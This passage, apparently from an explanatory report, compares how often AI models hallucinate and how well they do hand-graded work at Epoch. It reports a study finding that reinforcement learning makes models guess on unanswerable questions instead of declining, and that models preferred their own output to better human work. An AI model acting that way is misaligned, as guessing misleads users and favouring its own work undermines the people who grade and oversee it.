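On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off and between 25.7% and 33.5% with it on. More reasoning didn't reliably lower the rate, since the medium setting did worse than the low one. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Across all four subjects, the hallucination rate for DeepSeek's model was 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it. These comparisons vary how much a model reasons when it answers, so they don't measure the effect of the training itself. Measuring that would require testing the same model before and after the training.

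The training could even make models guess more. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse questions that have no answer. This is what we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring, especially since a mathematics problem with an answer key always has an answer. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 declined more often when it reasoned, while DeepSeek's model declined less often, so the effect evidently depends on the model.

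Epoch's tasks are harder to check against an answer key, and its staff graded the work by the standards they apply to one another. In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, with plenty of examples to follow, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the result was hard to read, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart.

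A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models it covered met the standard for an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmarks, which are mostly tests that are easy to grade. On the work that staff graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2. Two models that do equally well on tests with an answer key can therefore differ considerably on work without one.

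On research tasks, the models also relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. This preference is a reason for caution about replacing human graders with a model. A model that can't identify why the designer's chart is better won't fix its own, even with more rounds of revision. "Better" is the opinion of Epoch's staff, which matters because they have to publish the chart.

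Epoch's staff hand work over to a model once it is good enough. They dropped a basic chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and they now partly automate that step. They judged the charts by looking at them and did not first need an automatic test of chart quality.
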